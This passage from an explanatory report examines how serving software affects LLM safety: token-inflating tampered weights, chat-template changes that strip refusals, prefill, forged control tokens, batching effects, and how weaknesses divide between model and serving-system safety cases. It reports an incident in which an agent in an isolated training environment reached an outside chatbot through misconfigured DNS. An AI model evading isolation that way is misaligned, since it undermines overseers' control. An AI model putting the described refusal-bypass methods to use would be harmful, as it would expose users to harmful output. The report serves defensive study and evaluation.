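The models lost little accuracy overall but more on school mathematics, where Llama fell from 84.5 to 78.5 percent. Splitting the text as finely as possible multiplied Llama's tokens by 4.11, but it would have been easier to notice because it lowered Llama's average accuracy to 72.4 percent.

On 50 ordinary requests, the tampered Llama model used 2.56 times as many tokens and 2.44 times as much time as the untampered model, while the visible text was 10.3 percent shorter. A limit on characters or words would therefore miss the attack. Every user's request triggers it, so blocking suspicious users would not help either.

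A token cap limits the cost, but it also cuts short honest users' answers. With a cap of 2,000 tokens and a ratio of 2.5, the server would cut off any answer that normally takes more than 800 tokens. The operator can detect the tampering by running the finished text through the tokenizer again and comparing the new token count with the number generated. None of the five detectors in the study makes this comparison, and together they flagged the tampered model no more often than the original. The check takes little compute because it does not run the weights, and an operator can do it on sample answers before putting a model into service. Customers who pay by the token can make the same comparison if the tokenizer is public.

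### Making the end token more likely

An operator can also push a model to stop. In May 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, proposed giving each user a soft length limit that depends on a reputation score:

Lᵤ = Lₘᵢₙ + (Sᵤ / S₀) · (Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ)

Here Sᵤ is the user's current score, S₀ is the starting score, Lₘₐₓ is the server's cap, and Lₘᵢₙ is twice the average answer length. With an average of 500 tokens and a cap of 8,000, a user whose score has halved gets a soft limit of 4,500 tokens. Requests that use unusual amounts of computing lower the score.

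Once the answer passes the limit, the software raises the end token's logit, and raises it further if the answer repeats itself. Adding b to a logit multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ. When b is 5, an end token's probability therefore rises from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent, and the answer ends after about eight more tokens on average.

The defence also serves users with good scores first. Across six open-weight models and three kinds of attack, it generally completed more than four times as many honest requests per unit of time as a system that served everyone in order of arrival. Zhang and colleagues say it preserves normal performance when there is no attack. Their figures support this for five of the models, but Llama 70B took 67 percent longer to process the same requests with the defence.

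The defence worked less well against a newer attack. When Miao and colleagues applied it to the DeepSeek model above, the average answer fell from 13,346 to 6,698 tokens, still about 16 times the usual length. An instruction to reason in brief notes reduced it further, to 5,088. Raising the end token's logit can keep some users' answers from being cut off abruptly, but a hard cap on length is still needed.

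### Caps, budgets and fair scheduling

A hard cap on output length guarantees a limit on the computation used for one answer. Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which 10 percent of requests were hostile and the rest were simple factual questions.

| Length cap (tokens) | Computing time used by hostile requests | Fall in honest requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 27.4% | 28.5% |
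| 8K | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16K | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32K | 64.3% | 49.8% |

About ten points of each fall arise because hostile requests replaced honest ones. The simulated server handled one request at a time, so a server with continuous batching would probably do better. The lowest cap still left the attackers with more than a quarter of the computing time and would have cut off many legitimate answers to competition problems. On Li and colleagues' small server, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and only a cap of 128 kept the service stable.

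Operators therefore also need to limit each user's total token use. A limit of ten requests a minute allows 5,000 tokens a minute if each answer has 500 tokens, but 320,000 if each has 32,000. A token budget caps the total regardless of answer length, and can still leave room for an occasional long answer. An attacker with many accounts can get around the budget unless the operator can link them.

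Fair scheduling divides the server's time among requests instead of shortening answers. Li and colleagues let each request generate a fixed number of tokens before returning to the queue. This kept a larger server running under attack, whereas a detector for repeated text only delayed the collapse. Honest users with long answers had to wait longer, and the researchers warn that several attackers at once could still congest the queue. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* suggests limiting how much memory each customer can occupy, which addresses the memory shortage that made users wait in its tests.

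A hard cap on output length that allows for legitimate use, a token budget for each user and fair scheduling work best together, because each covers a different weakness. People who run open-weight models can set the same limits, and have reason to, because the attack consumes their own computing capacity.

A cap on each answer does not limit how many steps an agent takes, so operators also need to set a budget for the whole task to keep it from running endlessly. *LoopTrap* (2026) reports that hostile text meant to keep agents from treating a task as finished made them take 2.33 times as many steps on average.

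### Answers that end too early

Some attacks make a model stop too soon. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes inputs, including simple arithmetic problems, that made DeepSeek-R1 return an empty final answer. A follow-up, *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), found that inputs triggered the fault differently in the official model and in unofficial deployments. Test results from one deployment may therefore not apply to another.

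*When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) examines a related risk for models that check code for security flaws. It says that hostile text in the code could, among other effects, make the model produce an end token early or cut its reasoning short. If a program treats code as safe whenever the model gives no warning, an answer that stops early could hide a flaw.

These attacks work through tokens the model itself writes. There is very little research on the stop sequences that callers set, and Manu and colleagues list them among the settings they have yet to test. Even without an attacker, a stop sequence can cut off an answer if the string happens to occur in the text. Programs that rely on complete answers should therefore check for the parts they expect before acting on them.

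## What happens when a model is served differently from how it was tested?

A model may refuse far less often when the software around it differs from the software its developer tested it with. Open-weight models that refused nearly every harmful request have answered most of them after a change to the chat template alone. Ordinary software faults can also alter the template without producing an error message. Even at temperature 0, a busy server can answer the same request differently from an idle one, though this rarely affects whether the model refuses. A safety result therefore applies to the weights in the configuration that was tested.

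### Missing and altered templates

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent the 520 AdvBench requests to several chat models with and without the template's control tokens. The table shows the share of answers that a safety classifier judged harmful.

| Model | Normal template | No control tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% |
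| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (hosted) | 6.3% | 76.9% |

The measured increase depends on how the answers are judged. On Vicuna, 90.6 percent of the answers without control tokens contained no refusal phrase, more than twice the share that the classifier judged harmful, so many answers neither refused nor helped.

Giving a model another model's template weakened refusals much less in Mistral-7B and the two Llama models. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to at most 1.5 percent of requests, and Mistral-7B gave fewer harmful answers than with its own template. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were each tested with one replacement template. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 37.9 percent of requests and GPT-3.5 to 77.7 percent, about as many as without control tokens. A model can therefore keep refusing harmful requests when its template is unfamiliar, but developers can't assume that it will.

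*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) tested newer models and much smaller changes. With the default template, 11 of the 12 open-weight models gave harmful answers to less than 3 percent of the AdvBench requests. The researchers then generated 100 altered templates for each model. On average, 90.5 percent of requests got a harmful answer with the model's best template, and 98.2 percent did with at least one of its best five. For the six larger models, with 13 to 70 billion weights, the average with the best template was only slightly lower, at 86.3 percent.

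The altered templates hardly affected the models' other abilities. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 1.1 percent. When Shen and colleagues removed the template from Llama-3-8B entirely, accuracy fell by 30.2 percent. A quick check of a model's general ability could therefore reveal a missing template but not a slightly altered one.

These success rates describe the worst case, because the researchers picked the best templates after trying all of them on the same requests. An accidental change would probably do less harm. In a sample of 520 answers labelled by hand, their automated judge also counted 8 percent of the unsuccessful attacks as successes.

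Shen and colleagues propose training models on many different templates as a defence. Operators of hosted models could also prevent callers from changing the template and screen messages for text that imitates one. Shen's team did not test any of these measures, but Jiang and colleagues had tried similar training on Vicuna. For requests without control tokens, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 40.4 percent to zero, while the model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.28 to 6.02. A shorter training run reduced that rate to 2.6 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 33.3 percent of requests with a replacement template. Jiang's team trained and tested on the same kinds of alteration, so it is unclear whether the protection would extend to new ones.

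### A fault without an attacker

Outsiders normally can't change a hosted model's template, but the operator's own software can do so by mistake. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case involving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An engineer sent 4,000 test requests to the model through vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service.

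The engineer found three causes, all of them outside the weights:

- vLLM did not add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, it passed on only those template options that the model's software explicitly declared, and this option was not among them.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data format. The template expected plain text, so it wrote a fragment of program code into the prompt.
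- The program that reads tool calls expected identifiers in one exact form and discarded otherwise valid calls. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the identifiers in earlier messages before the model reads them.

The first fault resembles the template changes that Jiang and colleagues made on purpose. Nobody measured whether it also weakened Kimi K2's refusals. The fault produced no error, and the server completed 3,997 of the 4,000 requests, so an operator who monitored only failed requests would have thought the service was healthy.

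Fixing the template raised the number of valid tool calls to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed validation, some because the model called tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents calls to unavailable tools with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet have for this purpose. A host can therefore run the correct weights and template and still lack a safeguard that the developer's service provides.

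### Comparing hosts with the developer's service

According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users reported odd benchmark scores after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, and many of these came from incorrect decoding settings. In response, Moonshot set fixed values for temperature and top-p on its own service whenever the model reasons. It then compared its service with those of other companies that host its models and found widespread differences, though it gives no figures for individual hosts. Moonshot competes with those hosts, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

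Moonshot has published a set of tests for hosts. The first checks whether the service enforces the required settings, and the others cover reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, solving competition mathematics problems, calling tools and programming. The mathematics problems require very long answers, which can expose errors in a server's stored intermediate results or damage from compressing the weights. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

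According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a version of the tool-calling test, the software sends Moonshot's test conversations to the host and compares the host's tool calls and finish reasons with recorded results from Moonshot. Developers could compare refusals the same way by sending harmful requests. None of Moonshot's tests does this, so a host that passes them could still refuse less often than Moonshot's own service.

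### Why answers can change at temperature 0

Two correct servers can also give different results because computers round numbers, which means the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101.

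*CoRun* (2026) explains that a server's software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the processors busy, so a request's logits can shift slightly with the number of other requests in its batch. At temperature 0, this matters only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. The shift can then change which one the server picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

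The request's position in the batch and the amount of stored text that the server reuses can also affect the output. In the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), some groups of batch sizes gave identical results. The type of processor and the program used to compute attention, one part of the model's computation, also affected the output.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how server load affected answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0. Across three levels of load, the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answer changed on 790 problems and the final result on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the result on 16. As with sampling at higher temperatures, average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change.

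### How often the batch changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching also affects refusals. In the first experiment, three models, each with one to three billion weights, answered the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32. An automated scorer found a change in 0.51 percent of safety results but only 0.14 percent of results on ordinary tasks.

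Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of them by hand and judged 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. At that rate, a test with 500 prompts would show fewer than one real change on average.

A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than other tasks. Rates ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent. Models whose text changed most under batching also switched most often between refusing and answering. 159 answers became refusals, while 81 refusals became answers. These figures come from automated scoring, which had overstated the rate in the first experiment.

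Another experiment varied which requests shared a batch. It found no overall effect, but it could not have detected one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 individual changes, 28 were in the unsafe direction. Kadadekar considers this too little evidence to justify separating users' requests, partly because the server logs confirmed for only 22.1 percent of cases that the requests had run together.

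In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested the explanation directly by rerunning 55 cases from the first experiment that had seemed to change. In vLLM's normal mode, 22 changed again, but none did in a mode that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. This is strong evidence that the order of additions caused those changes, though only for small models on one type of server.

Batching therefore affects refusals much less than the template does. It matters most when a developer claims that a model always refuses a particular request, because a test on an idle server may miss a rare failure that occurs on a busy one.

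### The cost of repeatable answers

The usual remedy, which Thinking Machines popularised in 2025, is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang both offer modes based on it. These modes are slower because they use one method for each operation, even when another would be faster for that batch. In Xin and colleagues' tests, they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes, with the largest slowdowns on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

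A single request for repeatable answers can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which one such request forced the whole batch into the slower mode and cut the server's output by 56 percent. It proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it with a fixed order of additions and redoing any tokens that differ. *CoRun* instead fills each batch to a fixed size, so that the ordinary fast methods always divide the sums in the same way.

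Detent reduces the slowdown further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast methods already give the same result for every batch size, and that results differ when the server switches between methods. Detent chooses the methods in advance and keeps to them, and runs took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal operation. But the operator has to tune these choices to its traffic. One test took 4.17 times as long with choices tuned for a different kind of traffic.

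If answers were repeatable, an outside auditor with the same weights and configuration could rerun a logged request and check that the operator's server had produced exactly the logged answer. The auditor would need to reproduce the whole configuration, because Detent's guarantee does not cover changes such as a different number of processors.

A repeatable mode can also mislead a developer who uses it only for testing. The results will be consistent, but if the operator then switches to the faster mode, the developer won't have tested the setup that users get. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the same batch size and software that the operator uses to serve the model.

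### Testing each model at its own defaults

Researchers who compare several models have to decide whether to use the same settings for all of them. In their January 2026 study of 32 open-weight models, Li and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, because most users rely on them. The temperature was 0.6 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, 0.7 for its other version and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B.

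Such a study can show which models are safer at the settings their developers recommend, but not how much of the difference comes from the weights, because the settings vary too. Seed-OSS's higher temperature is unlikely to be the main reason it was among the most vulnerable families while Qwen3-Next was among the safest. In one comparison, Seed-OSS gave unsafe responses to 0.6 percent of requests without a prefill and 96.5 percent with one. Li and colleagues ranked models by their worst result on each collection of requests, so the prefill had a large effect on Seed-OSS's position.

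Test results do not carry over to a host that uses a different temperature or template. Using identical settings for every model would remove one difference between them, but might mean testing some models with settings that hardly anyone uses for them. To find out how much the settings matter, a developer has to vary them on the same model.

Li and colleagues also reduced error from the automated judge by having it classify each response nine times and taking the majority verdict. This makes the verdict on each response more reliable, but it doesn't measure how often the model would respond differently to the same request.

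### What a test report should state

The table lists the minimum detail a reader needs to repeat a safety test and to recognise when a server no longer matches the setup that was tested.

| Part of the configuration | What to report |
|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version, number format and any compression |
| Chat template | Fingerprint of the file, the system message, and options such as reasoning |
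| Tokenizer | Version, treatment of control tokens written in messages, and whether callers can send token numbers |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, top-k, length cap, and any prefill or required format |
| Caller's control | Which of these settings callers can change, and over what range |
| Samples | Number of answers per prompt, and whether the result is an average or counts any failure |
| Inference engine | Program and version, processors, batch size, and whether the repeatable mode is on |
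| Output and scoring | Filters, treatment of the reasoning, the judge, and its error rate in a manual check |

Kadadekar's description of the final experiment nearly meets this standard for the inference engine. It lists the versions of vLLM and two supporting programs, the processor type, the number format, the temperature and the maximum length. Kadadekar also warns that, in related studies, compressing the weights had much larger effects than batching, so developers should test compression first.

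A written description can still be wrong if the software silently ignores a setting, as vLLM did with Kimi K2. The engineer in that case recommends checking the final token IDs that reach the model. A developer could publish the correct token IDs for a few harmless conversations, including some with tool calls and empty messages. A host could then compare its own sequences with them in seconds and find most template or tokenizer faults before they affect users.

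Detecting faults that occur later in the process requires comparing answers, but a short test is enough for serious ones. If a fault makes a model answer half of the harmful requests it used to refuse, the chance that it still refuses all of 20 such requests is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Small changes are much harder to detect. A developer needs about 3,800 independent answers from each configuration to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise in harmful answers from 2 to 3 percent. An operator can therefore run a short test after every software update and run the full set of safety tests only after changes to the weights, template or decoding.

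## Which weaknesses belong in the model's safety case and which in the serving system's?

For a hosted model, most of the weaknesses described so far belong in the serving system's safety case, because the operator can fix them without relying on the model's behaviour. For an open-weight model, more of them belong in the model's safety case, because an attacker can download the weights and run them with any software. A few, such as susceptibility to persuasive plain-text instructions, belong in both, because neither the developer nor the operator can eliminate them alone.

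### What a safety case contains

A safety case begins with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Its authors break the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and industries such as carmaking and healthcare have since adopted it.

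Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The main claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, along one particular route to harm.
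- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, this help keeps the risk below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in use.

The claim about the level of risk needs the most evidence. The developer pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how long this takes, then uses these results to estimate how many novices would persist for that long and how much harm would follow. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer commits to correcting any growing problem within a fixed period, one month in the example.

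Some of the safety evidence depends on the software around the weights, so the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in actual use. If the red team tested a server that accepted only text, but the public server also accepts token IDs, the team's results would be too favourable even if it recorded them correctly.

The imaginary developer uses six safeguards, and only refusal training is entirely in the assistant's weights. The others are identity checks, classifiers for inputs and outputs, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates to the assistant and the classifiers. The example is therefore a safety case for a serving system that includes some claims about the model. Clymer and colleagues exclude open-weight models.

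### When the model lacks the dangerous ability

A developer can also argue that the model has no dangerous capabilities to protect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case that Google DeepMind could make against misuse. In an inability case, the developer uses tests to show that the model cannot help with the harm in question. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model could help and uses attempted attacks to show that the safeguards are sufficient.

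An inability case is largely immune to these attacks, because a prefill or a forged marker can remove a refusal but can't give the model knowledge it never had. Faults in the inference stack can still distort the evidence for such a case. The vLLM faults that eliminated most of Kimi K2's valid tool calls would have made the model look far less capable than it was, so a capability test on that server could have supported a false claim of inability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on the model's capability for this kind of reason.

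For safety cases based on red teaming, Shah and colleagues distinguish safeguards in the model, such as safety training, from those in the system, such as monitoring and restricted access. They recommend giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, for example full knowledge of the safeguards, because an attacker may put in much more effort than the red team. A developer could extend this to the inference stack by letting the red team write prefills or submit token numbers even if the public can't. The test would then show how much the service's safety depends on those restrictions.

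Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and that translating that difficulty into overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues tried to calculate the risk, but their calculation relies partly on experts' estimates of how attackers behave.

### The objection that these cases come too late

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised AI developers and researchers for writing safety cases that justify a finished system. In older safety-critical industries, engineers start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

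Two tokenizer problems, under-trained tokens and unlabelled control tokens, come from mistakes that are easy to correct early on. After release, fixes are partial, or each operator has to make them separately.

The criticism applies less to Clymer and colleagues' example, which plans for testing and corrections throughout the assistant's use. But their example takes the trained model as given, so it would not prompt anyone to question the vocabulary.

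Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case into components, such as a separate case for pretraining, because the stages of development affect each other. This objection could also apply to separate cases for a model and its serving system. They do accept that a safety case can analyse components as well as the whole. Their objection is strongest when two teams write their cases separately and nobody checks that the assumptions match.

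### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI has moved towards justifying safety earlier, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

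OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, describes four kinds of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the document, reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review assesses both the model and its safeguards.

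During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When staff use a model for real work, and later when the public does, the company depends more on alignment and classifiers. Staff get the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse in the same configuration as the public, so the company gains experience with the setup it will release.

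One of the research safeguards works regardless of how the model behaves. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the weights, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop.

An incident in September shows why an operator has to test such barriers. OpenAI had cut a training environment off from the internet, but an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates domain names into IP addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

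### Legal duties fall mainly on developers

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers providers of the most capable general-purpose models one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but companies that sign it recognise that their assessments should include, where foreseeable, the system's architecture and other software into which the model may be built. These can affect how well the safeguards work.

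Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the code sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. The report must identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail and explain the company's assumptions about how others will integrate the model into systems. A developer could state there that its results depend on a certain template or an interface without prefill.

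Safeguards must also withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, given how the company distributes the model. A company that releases weights therefore has more to justify than one that keeps them on its own servers. The safety margin must allow for the possibility that someone circumvents or switches off a safeguard.

The experts who led the drafting expected these obligations to cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The chapter is not aimed at companies that only host another developer's model, although signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with them.

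California's SB 53 likewise concentrates on developers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's safety framework must address how the developer secures unreleased weights, responds to safety incidents and manages risks from its internal use of models. The developer must publish a report when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law), the report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

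A developer could list the required template and settings among those conditions, but the law does not specifically require them. It is also unclear whether a model with a new template but unchanged weights would count as substantially modified. A separate hosting company that used the wrong template could therefore weaken a model's refusals without breaching these duties, though other laws might apply.

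OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal on cybersecurity, recommends that governments require developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This would give hosts a duty that the European chapter and SB 53 largely leave to developers. OpenAI would benefit from sharing responsibility, but it would still have at least three of the four roles because it develops, hosts and deploys its own models.

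### The argument for blaming the training

Geh and colleagues' tokenization experiments give a reason to put the weakness in the model's case. The model can understand a request split into unusual tokens and would refuse the same text in its usual tokens, so its safety training has failed to cover a form of input that the weights can process. A fix to the server would hide this failure but leave it in the model.

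Some of Wolf and colleagues' misspelled requests got unsafe answers even with normal tokenization, which supports the argument. A developer who relied only on retokenizing text would have missed this related weakness, which users can exploit by typing.

But an operator can sometimes block an attack better than retraining can, even when the weakness is in the weights. Consistency training did not stop the tokenization attack completely, and it made two of the three models much worse at following instructions. An operator who accepts only text stops the attack without making the model worse at following instructions. A safety case for a hosted model has to show that the harm will not occur, which doesn't require correcting every flaw in the weights.

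The argument is stronger for weaknesses that an interface can't remove. If the same gap in training also causes failures on ordinary typed text, the developer should include those failures in the model's safety case and count the tokenization attack as further evidence of the gap.

### The argument for guarantees outside the model

Yang and colleagues' nameless tokenization is the opposite approach. It guarantees that no text in a message can become a control token, as long as ordinary merges cannot produce one. The proof covers every possible message, including untested ones, and still holds if the developer replaces the weights but keeps a suitable vocabulary.

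Testing a trained model cannot give comparable assurance. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, a developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker can choose different ones. So if an operator can obtain a guarantee for part of the problem, that part reasonably belongs in the serving system's case.

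The guarantee covers which tokens reach the model, not how the model responds to them. An operator who claims the proof rules out prompt injection would be greatly overstating it.

An operator can also choose a weaker remedy by mistake. For example, the usual protective option skips unlabelled control tokens. The serving system's safety case therefore needs evidence, such as an audit of every control token, that the guarantee applies to the vocabulary and server in use.

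### The argument from open weights

People who run downloaded weights can remove filters, prefill the model's responses and submit any tokens they like, so it seems that the safety case for an open-weight model should consider only the model's own behaviour.

This conclusion is too optimistic about the model's behaviour. Whoever can change the software can also edit the weights to remove refusals, as in the edited models that Struppek and colleagues tested. Refusals are therefore weak evidence of safety against a skilled attacker who has the weights, and the developer needs an inability case.

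Outer safeguards also remain useful for an open-weight model when they protect the person who could remove them. A company whose agent reads web pages wants protection from forged markers and has no reason to disable it. Someone who downloads a model with a tampered template has no reason to disable a safeguard against tampering either. The argument overlooks these users because it assumes that everyone who runs a model is an attacker.

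### A rule for dividing the weaknesses

Each argument is partly right. A weakness belongs in the serving system's safety case if the operator can rule it out whatever the model does, and in the model's if the model has to withstand it whatever software is used.

Shah and colleagues apply a similar idea to models that might deliberately act against their developers' wishes. They treat the model like an untrusted employee and restrict its access, so the system can limit harm even if training has failed.

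The rule needs two qualifications. An operator could prevent every attack by shutting down the service, so a remedy counts only if the service can still do its stated job. When someone else runs the weights, where a weakness belongs depends on whether that person is the likely attacker or the likely victim.

Some weaknesses meet neither condition, because the operator can only limit them and the developer can only make them rarer. These belong in both safety cases. The table applies the rule to the attacks and faults covered so far. In its last column, "serving system" means the software used by whoever runs the downloaded model.

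| Weakness | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cut into unusual tokens | Serving system: accept only text or tokenize again | Model |
| Under-trained tokens and incomplete characters | Model: audit the vocabulary | Model |
| Token planted through a vocabulary transplant | Model: test the combined weights | Model |
| Vocabulary that reveals training data | Model: choose the text and prune rare tokens | Model |
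| Forged control tokens | Serving system: encode messages separately | Serving system |
| Persuasive instructions in plain text | Both | Both |
| Hidden instructions in a tampered template | Serving system: use a trusted template | Serving system |
| Template that runs code | Serving system: use a sandbox | Serving system |
| Risky sampling settings | Serving system: fix the settings | Model |
| Repeated tries | Both | Model |
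| Prefill | Serving system: reject it | Model |
| Format that excludes refusals | Both | Model |
| Theft of the last layer | Serving system: restrict logit bias | Does not arise |
| Recovery of a hidden prompt | Serving system: keep secrets out of it | Serving system |
| Answers that do not end | Serving system: limit length and total use | Serving system |
| Weights trained to waste tokens | Serving system: compare token counts before use | Serving system |
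| Answers that end too early | Both | Both |
| Template damaged by a software fault | Serving system: check the final tokens | Serving system |
| Refusals that change with the batch | Serving system: use a repeatable mode | Serving system |

Five weaknesses move entirely into the model's safety case when the weights are public: unusual tokens, sampling settings, repeated tries, prefill and restrictive formats. In all five, the attacker wants a harmful answer and would remove any safeguard in the way. Most of the weaknesses that stay in the serving system's safety case harm its operator or the operator's customers.

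"Model" in the last column means that no other safeguard can be relied on against that attacker, though the developer may not know how to solve the problem. For example, training can make harmful answers rarer under risky sampling settings, but nobody has shown that a model refuses equally well under every way of choosing tokens.

### Splitting the blame for a restrictive format

Structured output is a hard case because an operator can eliminate the danger only by removing a feature that many applications need. It is better to let a refusal override any required format. The operator can guarantee that this option exists, but whether it is used depends on the model.

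Existing measurements give a rough idea of how much each safety case has to cover. When hosted models had to answer in Python, their average rate of harmful output rose from 22.0 to 67.4 percent. The serving system's case would have to cover the increase of about 45 points, and the model's case would have to cover the original 22 percent.

The calculation is

S_open = (S_open − S_closed) + S_closed

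where S_open is the attack's success rate with the weakness in the serving system present, and S_closed is the rate after the operator has removed it. The difference belongs to the serving system, and the developer has to reduce what remains or show that another safeguard covers it.

If an operator keeps a format that makes refusals impossible, the developer has to test the model in that format. The model's safety case would then include training it to write harmless code when it can't refuse. Ordinary refusal training doesn't cover this, so the operator and developer need to agree on it beforehand.

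### Forged markers that still persuade

For forged markers, the same calculation gives very different results on different models. In Zhan and colleagues' tests of harmful actions, encoding the markers as ordinary text reduced attack success by 58 points on Llama-3.1-8B, leaving 40, but by only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, leaving 75. Operators therefore can't use a test on another model to decide how much of the weakness belongs to the model and how much to the serving system.

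Sometimes the difference is negative, as when nameless tokenization made forged system messages more effective on Llama-3.1-8B. Assigning the control tokens a share of the attack's success then makes no sense. An operator who removes a weakness should repeat the attack tests on the whole system before claiming the risk has fallen.

Part of what remains also belongs in the serving system's case, because the operator can set rules outside the model that block harmful actions, such as payments to unapproved accounts. The operator can't write a comparable rule against a misleading summary, so either the model's case has to cover such errors or the operator has to state that people should check the summaries before relying on them.

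### Repeated tries depend on both sides

An operator can limit repeated tries but can't forbid them, since honest users also rephrase and resend their requests. Clymer and colleagues' method accounts for this by measuring the time an attacker spends. In their main test, the developer tells the red team when it would have banned an account, instead of banning it, and adds a separate group's estimate of how long a new account would take to get.

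A simplified version shows how the two safeguards combine. Suppose that each try succeeds with a small probability p and takes t hours, the operator bans an account after k suspicious tries, and a new account costs c hours. If the attacker usually needs many more than k tries, the expected time is roughly

(1 / p) · (t + c / k)

If each try takes one minute and succeeds with probability p = 0.1 percent, an attacker who is never banned needs about 17 hours on average. If the operator bans the account after 20 tries and a new one takes five hours to get, the expected time rises to about 267 hours. Reducing p to 0.01 percent through training would raise it further, to about 2,670 hours.

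Account bans achieve little if the model often gives in, because an attacker then usually succeeds before the operator bans the account. Both safety cases are therefore needed to judge the risk. The model's case should report how often the model gives in (p) on the prompts where it fails most, and the serving system's case should report how many tries an attacker can make and how much each ban costs the attacker.

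For a downloaded model, c / k is zero because there are no accounts to ban. An attacker can also run many copies at once, which reduces the waiting time further.

### Repackaged files with no clear owner

The developer of an open-weight model tests one set of files, but many users download a version that a volunteer has compressed. The volunteer usually makes no safety claims about it, and the download website only hosts it. Unless the developer, the volunteer or the website accepts responsibility for the compressed version, the safety case does not cover it.

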